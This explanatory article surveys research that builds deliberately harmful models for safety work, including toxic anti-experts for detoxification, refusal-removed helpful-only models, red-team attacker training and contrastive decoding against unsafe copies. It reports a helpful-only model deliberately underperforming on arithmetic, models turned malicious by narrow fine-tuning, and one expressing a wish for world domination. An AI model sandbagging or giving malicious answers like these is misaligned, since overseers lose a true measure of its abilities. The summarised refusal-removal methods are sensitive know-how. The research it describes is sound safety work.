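# Building deliberately harmful AI models to make other models safer

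## What is a deliberately harmful model for?

A deliberately harmful model is an AI model that researchers train or alter to produce harmful output or to attack other models, so that they can use it for safety work. These models vary greatly in size and in what they do.

In a small-scale example, Liu, Sap and colleagues (*DExperts*, 2021) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 160,000 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic. They then ran this toxic model alongside an ordinary one and lowered the probability of words the toxic model favoured, which made the ordinary model's output less toxic.

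In *GPT-Red*, one of the larger projects, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to write prompt injections, which are instructions from an untrusted source, such as a web page, meant to take over a model's behaviour. OpenAI then used the attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, to ignore them.

### Logits, weights and refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

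P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a model is choosing among only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 1 from the first logit lowers that token's probability to 42%, the same as the second token's new probability. Some safety methods adjust the logits before the model picks a token, without changing the model itself.

The logits depend on the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. The most common way to change it is fine-tuning, which means continuing training from the existing weights on a smaller, more focused set of examples. Fine-tuning can take very little computation. Liu and colleagues, for example, built their smallest toxic model in 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

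An adapter further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices for a rank-16 LoRA contain about 131,000 in total. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

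After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a model mostly just continues whatever text it gets. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 safe completions* describes a recent assistant trained to answer safe requests fully, to give only the harmless part of an answer when a request could serve good or bad ends, and to refuse clearly when no safe answer exists. Such training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a harmful answer out of a model despite its training.

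A helpful-only model follows instructions but lacks the usual training to refuse harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by filtering safety-related questions and refusals out of the training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query. Developers can also start from a finished assistant and train the refusals away. They want such models because refusals hide what a model can do. OpenAI gave some to the UK AI Security Institute for testing (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). A related kind of model, the unsafe copy, is a version of an assistant that researchers have fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, usually to compare it with the original.

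### Something to subtract

Liu and colleagues' toxic model is an anti-expert, a model trained on undesirable text and used to adjust another model's logits. The method lowers a token's score when the anti-expert gives it a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. Choosing tokens from the difference between two sets of predictions is called contrastive decoding, and it does not strictly require a harmful model. Self-CD, a baseline in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), contrasts one model's predictions with and without a safety prompt.

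Subtraction also works on the weights. Fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful data, take the difference between its weights and the original's, and the result is a harm vector. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) keeps only the m largest entries of that difference, sets the rest to zero, and subtracts a scaled version from the original:

H = θ_harmful − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base − λH′

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, H′ is the trimmed harm vector and λ sets how hard to push.

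Subtracting predictions and subtracting weights look like unrelated tricks, but Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, found a link between them. They score a piece of text x by how much more probable an ordinary model finds it than a toxic model does, s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x). If the toxic model's weights differ from the base model's by a small amount τ, then to a first approximation

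s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p_base(x)

The gradient on the right is the direction the weights move when the base model trains on x. Fine-tuning on high-scoring text therefore pushes the weights away from toxicity, roughly as subtracting τ would. The approximation gets worse the further toxic training has moved the weights.

Text has a practical advantage over a harm vector because it can be used to train any model. Lu and colleagues made one toxic version of GPT-2 XL from 25,150 examples of hate speech and used it to generate detoxifying text. Fine-tuning on that text made three larger models from other developers less toxic.

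### Something that locates harm

Researchers can also use a harmful model to locate harmful behaviour inside a network. For *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected answers to harmful requests from a jailbroken version of each model they studied. They multiplied each of the model's weights by the gradient of the loss on those answers, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. They then zeroed the weights that contributed most to the harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

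The selected weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing them sharply cut harmful answers under jailbreaks, even when the jailbreak had also disabled the model's ability to refuse. General abilities mostly survived, though the altered models refused some harmless questions, such as ones about personal finance. The method seems to disrupt how a model produces harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour, which matters for anyone hoping to release weights publicly.

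Other researchers compare a model before and after harmful training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, calls this model diffing, which means looking for differences in features or circuits between two models. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with a recognisable concept. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, such as car maintenance, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and ranked them by how much the bad training had increased each one's activity.

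Ten features strongly controlled the behaviour, and the strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed the malice, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The feature may also have a practical use, since it sometimes indicated misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

Some features may shift only because the training data was about cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by training two models, one on subtly harmful answers and one on harmless answers from the same field. Comparing the two models cancels out changes due to the subject matter.

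### Something to train against

An attacker model, or red-team generator, writes inputs meant to make another model, the defender, misbehave. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple training loop. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to write malware, and writes a prompt. The defender replies, and a third model, the judge, checks the reply against a list of criteria. The attacker gets a low reward for garbled output, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that succeeds.

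That loop improves only the attacker. Improving safety also requires training the defender on the attacks. In self-play, the attacker and defender learn together, and each becomes harder for the other to beat. GPT-Red was trained this way.

The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attacks that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack works. The two are easy to confuse and can differ widely. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, ten independent tries per scenario will break about 65% of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues report both measures, for different experiments.

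### When the harmful model has to be present

These uses make very different demands once the safer model is in service.

| Use | What the harmful model supplies | Needed when the safer model is deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting predictions (Liu and colleagues) | Logits, at every token | Yes |
| Subtracting weights (*ProSocialAlign*) | One harm vector | No |
| Fine-tuning on contrastive text (Lu and colleagues) | One batch of text | No |
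| Locating harm (Orgad and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Harmful answers, or altered features to study | No |
| Training against an attacker (Wallace and colleagues) | Attacks, during training and testing | No |

Running the harmful model during generation slows the service down. Liu and colleagues' method took two to three times as long to generate text as the base model alone. The operator also has to keep the harmful weights for as long as the service runs, whereas a lab that uses a harm vector could delete the harmful model once it has computed the vector.

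Attacker models are normally kept from users, but *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) is an exception. It trains one language model to turn a starting prompt into an attack, using hidden reasoning, and then to defend against that attack. There is no separate attacker to withhold, so the model that users receive has also been trained to attack.

### Disposition and skill

A model can be called harmful because it no longer refuses harmful requests, which is a disposition, or because it has learned to do something damaging well, which is a skill. Liu and colleagues' anti-expert has the disposition but almost no skill, while GPT-Red has a great deal of skill.

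The disposition is easy to produce. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) removed refusals from a range of publicly available models with what they call a relatively simple recipe. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, a Chinese model, went from refusing 89% of harmful test requests to refusing none, while its score on a mathematics test fell from 87% to 80%. Zhao and Dong call the loss of ability minor, which is fair for most of their larger models but less so for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, which dropped from 75% to 63%. Anyone can download the modified models. There is also a commercial market for such models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* profiles Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

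Skill is harder to add than compliance, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment that tried to add both. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how dangerous a determined criminal could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. Rewarding the model for complying brought refusals close to 0% and preserved its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version with further biology training and no refusals beat the human expert baseline. Part of that gain was new ability, but much of it was existing ability that refusals had hidden.

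The model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to train away. Training on 264 hacking puzzles changed its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it got hints. These results are from a 2025 model and don't show what the same training would do for a stronger one.

Willingness to attack and skill at attacking can occur separately. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started from a safety-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and it still became a more effective attacker, including on goals that were not in its training. In one of the GPT-Red experiments, the attacker began as a helpful-only model and was willing to attack from the start. Its early versions were still poor at breaking defenders, and it became good at this only through self-play.

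A model that is willing to comply with harmful requests isn't necessarily malicious, though careless training can produce both traits. Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suicide. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a study of several helpful-only models, reports worse behavior in Jinx, whose answers recommended crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at arithmetic when a high score would have interfered with a goal it had been given, and it did so more often than the ordinary version. This is a serious defect because labs use helpful-only models to find out how much a model can do. In the same study, training the model in a consistent helpful-only character as well as in compliance greatly reduced several of these problems, but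 not the deliberate underperformance.

The risks depend on the type of model. If a helpful-only version of a weak public model leaks, it probably adds little to the harm people could already do, because they can download equivalents. The danger grows with what the underlying model knows, so leaking a helpful-only version of a frontier model could do much more harm. A trained attacker is dangerous because of the expertise its training added, which a thief would get without having to do the training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping GPT-Red separate from the models the company deploys. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender together, recommends keeping the attacker's saved weights and collected attack prompts in controlled settings.

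## How does subtracting a toxic model clean up text?

Liu and colleagues named their method DExperts, short for decoding-time experts. Decoding is the step that turns a language model's scores into a choice of token.

The method runs three models side by side. The base model, usually GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights, produces the text that needs cleaning up. The anti-expert is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on toxic comments. The expert is another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on 1.4 million comments that no human rater had marked as toxic, taken from the same collection.

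### Combining the three predictions

At every step, each of the three models produces its own logits. If z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, DExperts draws the next token from

P̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment and was 2 in the toxicity experiments. At that setting, a token's base logit changes by twice the difference between its expert and anti-expert logits. It rises if the expert's logit is higher, falls if the anti-expert's is higher, and stays the same if the two are equal.

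Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit, z | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Expert logit, z⁺ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Anti-expert logit, z⁻ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted logit (α = 2) | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Probability before | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Probability after | 6% | 77% | 17% |

Token 1 was the base model's most likely choice and is now the least likely. Token 3's logit is unchanged, and its probability falls only because token 2's probability rises.

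Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule also has a product form:

P̃(token) ∝ P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so a final rescaling makes the results add up to 100%. In the example, the expert gives token 1 a probability of 27% and the anti-expert gives it 58%. The ratio is 0.48, and squaring it gives 0.23, the fraction of its weight that token 1 keeps before the rescaling. Token 2 has a ratio of 2.1, so its weight is multiplied by about 4.5.

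Because the adjustment depends on this ratio, it can make a word less likely even if the word isn't offensive in itself. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his" as the next word, and DExperts can use that difference to steer away from a violent sentence, even though neither word would be on a list of banned words.

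### Why unlikely tokens go first

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and at any point in a sentence most of them would be nonsense. The base model gives each of these a tiny probability, but the adjustment could make it much larger. Suppose the example had a fourth token with a base logit of −4, which gives it a probability of about 0.1%. If the expert's logit for this token were 3 higher than the anti-expert's, the adjustment would add 6, raising the token's probability to 32%.

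DExperts therefore removes unlikely tokens before adjusting any logits. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose base probabilities add up to at least 90%, a standard technique called nucleus sampling, and sets every other logit to minus infinity. The expert and anti-expert can then only reorder tokens that were already plausible. This keeps the text fluent, but if every plausible next token leads to toxic text, DExperts can only pick the least toxic one.

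### The 2021 results

The main test used 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts taken from web pages. Harmless prompts show how often an ordinary user would run into toxic text without asking for it. Each method produced 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Perspective API, an automatic scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

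The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives perplexity, which measures fluency by how well a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. A perplexity of 25 means that GPT-2 XL's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
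|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic web text) | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi (a smaller model estimates how toxic each next token would be) | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.20 |

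The full method cut the chance of a toxic continuation to about a quarter of its original level but made the text moderately less fluent. The variety of the wording hardly changed. Small helper models (124 million weights each) removed slightly more toxicity than large ones, but the resulting text was less fluent.

The toxic model seems to matter more than the clean one. Generating text directly from the non-toxic expert barely helped, while subtracting the anti-expert without adding the expert brought the figure down to 0.191. The comparison is imperfect because in the first case the expert replaced the base model instead of steering it. Still, it suggests that training on clean text is a poor substitute for an explicit model of what to avoid.

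Human raters saw a smaller difference. For 120 prompts, crowdworkers compared continuations from DExperts and GPT-2 in pairs. They rated DExperts less toxic 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. The difference may be smaller because the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations, while each rater saw only one from each model. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's 0.520 chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that only about 3% of its continuations were toxic, so most pairs would have differed little in toxicity. *ReproHum #0927-3*, a later attempt to reproduce the human evaluation, got higher ratings for DExperts on both toxicity and fluency, though the competing methods' scores rose too.

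Liu and colleagues also used the GPT-2 expert and anti-expert to steer GPT-3 Ada, whose weights they didn't have because OpenAI offered it only through an online interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but that was enough for DExperts to reduce the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111. Combining the models was easier because GPT-2 and GPT-3 divide text into the same tokens, so their logits correspond. DExperts can't work with a service that reveals no probabilities. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no logits and instead adjusts the numerical representation of the input.

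### Subtracting without an expert

Clean text from the right source isn't always available, so Liu and colleagues also tried the anti-expert alone. They put the base model in the expert's place, which turns the formula into

P̃ = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

In the three-token example, token 1's probability now falls only to 33%, compared with 6% under the full method. The base model learned from toxic web text and gives token 1 the same logit as the anti-expert, so the contrast between the two models is weaker.

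Subtracting the anti-expert also affects style, because the anti-expert learned from online comments and GPT-2 from web pages. The subtraction pushes the output away from the way people write comments as well as from toxicity. An expert trained on harmless comments has much the same style as the anti-expert, so adding it largely cancels out the effect on style. This probably explains why perplexity doubled to 52.02 and the output became more repetitive when the expert was missing.

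A second experiment, on sentiment, showed a more basic weakness of using an anti-expert alone. Liu and colleagues trained an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones, then used them to steer GPT-2 towards positive text. The hardest prompts were ones that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. On these prompts, 36.42% of the new continuations were positive with both models, but only 4.43% were with the anti-expert alone. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since α was 3.2 for the full method and 2 for the anti-expert alone. Still, the failure makes sense, because moving away from negative text can lead to neutral or incoherent text as easily as to positive text. This matters less for toxicity, where almost any harmless continuation will do.

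The loss of fluency may be avoidable. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained their harmful model on toxic comments only and used no expert. It consists of the base model plus 100 "virtual tokens", which are trained vectors placed before the prompt to make the output toxic. Instead of subtracting logits, they subtract probabilities:

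P̃ = P + α(P − P⁻)

Any negative result becomes zero. With the chosen α of 5, the probabilities in the three-token example become 16%, 78% and 6%. On GPT-2 Large, perplexity was 27.54, close to that of the base model alone. This may be because the toxic model differs from the base by only 100 vectors, so comparing the two shows fewer irrelevant differences.

*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) uses two searchable stores of text, one toxic and one non-toxic, instead of a harmful model. At each step it looks up similar passages in both, turns the tokens that followed them into two sets of logits, and puts these into the DExperts formula. It removed nearly as much toxicity as DExperts and took 43% less time. Leaving out the non-toxic store raised perplexity from 27.11 to 38.51, which again suggests that a clean counterpart helps keep the text fluent.

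### How much toxic text it takes

An anti-expert needs little data. Liu and colleagues cut the training sets for their expert and anti-expert to 40,960 tokens each, which left the anti-expert with about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the original set. Fine-tuning took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Together, the two models reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, the best earlier method in the comparison, and larger datasets reduced it further. A website could therefore build an anti-expert for its own definition of harmful language from a few hundred examples.

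Small datasets have worked less well outside English. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis et al., 2024) applied DExperts to mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, using about 1,600 to 3,500 toxic comments per language. Across English and five other European languages, the average score of the most toxic continuation fell by 28%, from 0.37 to 0.27, compared with 40% in the original English experiment. The reduction ranged from 44% in Russian to 16% in Portuguese, and with machine-translated training data it averaged only 12% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Some of this variation may come from Perspective, which scores equivalent sentences differently across languages.

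### What the toxicity scorer measures

Nearly all of these results depend on Perspective, whose scores have changed over time because Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly, often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, with about 10,000 changing from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Some of the original scores were wrong. For example, the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" originally scored 0.84 but scored 0.11 in 2023.

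The 2021 figures for DExperts therefore come from a scorer that no longer exists. For the *Goodtriever* experiments, Pozzobon and colleagues ran DExperts again on the same 10,000 prompts and used a newer version of the scorer. GPT-2 Large's chance of a toxic continuation was now 0.25 instead of 0.520, and with DExperts it was 0.02 instead of 0.128. DExperts raised perplexity only from 24.66 to 27.15. The method still clearly reduced toxicity under the new scorer, and by a larger proportion than before.

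Comparisons that mix old and new scores are less reliable. Niu and colleagues report a chance of 0.115 for their method and conclude that it beats DExperts at 0.128. But their figures for DExperts and the other rival methods exactly match the 2021 table, which suggests that they copied those figures. If they scored their own output with a version of Perspective like the one used for *Goodtriever*, the right comparison would be with 0.02, and DExperts would do much better than their method. Their perplexity result avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on Perspective.

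Perspective is also biased. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the scorer and reports that it too often flags African-American English, writing about LGBTQIA+ people and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A method can therefore improve its score by avoiding certain dialects and mentions of certain groups. Perspective also tends to miss hate speech that contains no offensive words, and avoiding the hate speech it misses doesn't improve a method's score.

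There is good evidence that detoxified models avoid language used by or about minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GeDi, DAPT and two other methods on harmless tweets. One method raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Ordinary GPT-2 was already about three times worse at predicting African-American English than white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times worse.

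Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the training labels. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the dialect and mentions of minorities are both overrepresented among comments labeled toxic. They didn't test DExperts, but its anti-expert was trained on the same Jigsaw dataset. If an anti-expert gives extra probability to a dialect, the combined system will avoid that dialect. The damage is therefore likely to be similar, and a scorer with the same bias would count it as a reduction in toxicity.

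Jigsaw supplied both the labelled comments that Liu and colleagues used to train DExperts and Perspective, the tool that scored its output. Human raters labelled those comments, so Hartmann and colleagues overstate the circularity when they list DExperts among methods that took their training labels from Perspective and were then graded by it. Human ratings of the output are the best protection against this problem, and they favour DExperts by a smaller margin than Perspective's scores do.

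*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that automatic toxicity scores diverge from human judgements. So once a model scores close to zero, it is unclear whether lowering the score further improves the text for readers or only adds to the side effects.

Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the scorer's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference, but researchers will need a different scorer for new output from DExperts or its successors.

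### The 2026 replication

In May 2026, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar reported a new test of DExperts in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They downloaded the public copies of the original small expert and anti-expert and used them to steer GPT-2 Small. They changed several settings from 2021, generating one continuation per prompt instead of 25, reducing α from 2 to 1.5, and adding a penalty for repeated words.

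Without DExperts, 4.2% of continuations were toxic, and with it none were. This result isn't directly comparable with the 12.8% from 2021, because it counts single continuations and comes from a newer scorer. The *Goodtriever* rerun is a closer comparison. It found a 2% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, which is roughly 0.1% per continuation if each is equally likely to be toxic, so a sample of a few hundred could easily contain none. The two results are compatible, although the models differ in size.

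Surana and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, so it's hard to say how close to zero the true rate is. After zero failures in n independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for 300 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000.

They also conclude that quality remained acceptable, but they report no measure of fluency. This is a serious gap because they changed α and added the repetition penalty after early outputs were repetitive. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) shows how repetition can distort a safety score. In tests of a different technique, which edits a model's weights, it found cases where unsafe answers nearly disappeared because the output had collapsed into repetitive, almost meaningless text. It calls this pseudo-detoxification. The earlier perplexity results make a complete collapse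 unlikely for DExperts, but they don't cover the settings used here.

The two studies' results differ most on speed. Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation. The small expert and anti-expert in the 2021 study only doubled the time, from 0.094 to 0.186 seconds. Running three models of equal size one after another should take about three times as long as running one, so most of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from Surana and colleagues' implementation. UniDetox avoids the slowdown because it needs no extra models during generation.

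The newest part of the study is a test on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without slurs or swearing. DExperts continued these prompts safely 98.5% of the time, and Surana and colleagues call the drop from 100% a "robustness gap". Their explanation is plausible, since the anti-expert was trained mainly on openly abusive comments and may give little extra probability to polite prejudice. They also report a "double penalty" because these continuations took 3.2 seconds instead of 2.0, which they attribute to the method needing more computation for difficult prompts. But DExperts does the same calculations for every token of any text. The ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would account for nearly all of the extra time.

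The 98.5% figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. Perspective often misses this kind of prejudice, so the real failure rate could be higher, though it also flags harmless mentions of minorities, which could make the measured rate too high. Surana and colleagues also never ran GPT-2 on ToxiGen without DExperts, so we can't tell how much toxic text DExperts removed. It removed most of it if GPT-2 alone would have produced toxic text 10% of the time, but none if the rate would have been 1.5% anyway.

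## Does contrast with an unsafe copy make a chat assistant safer?

DExperts steered models that continue text, where the harm lies in the words themselves. A chat assistant can do harm in polite language by agreeing to a request it should have refused. Instructions for making a poison needn't contain any rude words, so a model trained on abusive comments would be little help in avoiding them.

The contrast therefore has to separate compliance from refusal. Much of that choice happens in the first words of a reply, where "Sure" usually leads to an answer and "Sorry" to a refusal. An unsafe copy seems well suited to providing this contrast. It shares the assistant's knowledge, style and vocabulary, so in principle the two should agree on harmless requests and differ on harmful ones.

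### SafeInfer

In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on the 7-billion-weight chat versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, two families of openly downloadable models. They made the unsafe copy by fine-tuning a model of the same family on about 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers.

SafeInfer has two stages, and only the second uses the unsafe copy. In the first, the researchers give the assistant prompts full of harmful questions with safe answers and record the average activity of certain attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. They add these averages into a single vector and inject it at half strength into the assistant's ninth layer whenever the assistant generates text.

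The second stage compares the assistant's probabilities, P, with the unsafe copy's, P⁻. For each token it takes the larger of the two, rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, and subtracts almost all of that from the assistant's own probabilities:

C = max(P, P⁻) / Z

P_new ∝ P − 0.99 × C

Z is the total needed for the rescaling. Here is an invented example for the first word of a reply to a harmful request, with negative results set to zero:

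| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, P | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unsafe copy, P⁻ | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Larger of the two, rescaled, C | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| P − 0.99C | 20.4% | −22.8% | 3.4% |
| Final probability | 86% | 0% | 14% |

"Sure" disappears because the unsafe copy gives it a much higher probability than the assistant does. "Sorry" is still six times as likely as "The". Taking the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token preserves the ratios between tokens that the unsafe copy doesn't make more likely, because they all lose the same fraction. If the two models' probabilities are identical, every token loses the same fraction and rescaling restores the original probabilities. Subtracting 99% of the unsafe copy's probabilities instead would have almost eliminated "The" needlessly.

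Banerjee and colleagues asked the models harmful questions from six test sets and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Its verdicts matched human ones more than 93% of the time. One of the sets, HarmEval, also supplied the training questions for the unsafe copy, so the averages below cover only the other five.

| Method | Harmful answers, Llama-2 | Harmful answers, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 31.2% | 63.6% |
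| Injected vector only | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Self-CD (one model, with and without a safety prompt) | 8.4% | 43.0% |
| Unsafe copy only | 4.8% | 35.0% |
| SafeInfer (vector and unsafe copy) | 3.5% | 32.2% |

Most of the safety gain comes from the unsafe copy. Llama-2's harmful answers fell by almost 90%, but Mistral still answered about a third of the questions harmfully. A likely reason for the difference is that subtraction can only promote a refusal that was already among the assistant's candidate responses. Llama-2 refused much more often to begin with, so it had more refusals to promote.

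The gap widened when the questions were phrased as programming tasks, such as a request to write a function that carries out the harmful act. On questions about technology, this phrasing raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 43% to 87%, and SafeInfer lowered it to 17%. For Mistral, SafeInfer lowered the rate only from 58% to 46%.

General ability barely changed. Llama-2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.9% to 46.5%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 22.3% to 22.1%. Mistral lost 0.4 points on each.

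### A harmful prompt instead of a harmful model

An assistant's weights still contain the ability to comply, and the right prompt can bring it out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, therefore replaced the unsafe copy with a harmful prompt to the same model. At each step the model reads the conversation twice, once after a "safeguarding" prompt and once after an "adversarial" one, and the method combines the two sets of logits:

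z_new = z_safe − 0.5 × z_adversarial

Both prompts consist of trained vectors, like the virtual tokens in Niu and colleagues' toxic model. Zhao and colleagues started with ordinary written instructions, then adjusted the vectors so that one prompt made the model refuse harmful requests and the other made it accept them. Including harmless requests in the training data helped keep the safeguarding prompt from making the model refuse everything. The tuning left the model's own weights unchanged and took less than three minutes per model.

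The tests covered seven models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests from each of five test sets. ChatGPT judged 71.4% of the answers harmless when the models had an ordinary written safety prompt, and 92.4% with the method. Models with little or no safety training improved the most. For the two best-trained models, Vicuna and Mistral, the figure rose by only about 5 points, though that removed nearly two thirds of their harmful answers. Vicuna did just as well with a simpler contrast that used handwritten prompts or none, so learning the prompts did not improve its results.

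The harmful prompt depends heavily on having a safe one beside it. Zhao and colleagues tried different pairs of prompts on an uncensored version of Llama-2, a public model trained without safety examples:

| Prompts contrasted | Harmless answers, AdvBench | Harmless answers, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding minus adversarial | 96% | 95% |
| Safeguarding minus no prompt | 92% | 68% |
| No prompt minus adversarial | 18% | 15% |

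Subtracting the adversarial prompt from the unprompted model did not help, probably because contrast cannot bring out refusals in a model that has no tendency to refuse. Subtracting it from the safeguarded model helped a lot on one test set and a little on the other. On an uncensored Llama-3, it added only 1 to 3 points.

The method still relies on a harmful model for the example answers used to train the prompts. These came from the uncensored Llama-2, although answers from two other models worked about as well. A developer could delete that model once the prompts were ready.

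### Was the unsafe copy needed?

Nobody appears to have tested SafeInfer and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding in the same experiment, and their published scores aren't directly comparable. On AdvBench, Mistral without either method gave harmful answers 65% of the time in the SafeInfer paper and 17% in the Adversarial Contrastive Decoding paper, where it had a written safety prompt. The two papers also used different judges and samples.

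The closest thing to a direct comparison is in the SafeInfer results, where the unsafe copy beat Self-CD by about 4 points on Llama-2 and 8 on Mistral. But Self-CD is a weak baseline. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a method for reducing over-refusal, and in that paper's tests, three newer models refused 93% of malicious requests on average with Self-CD, compared with more than 99% without it.

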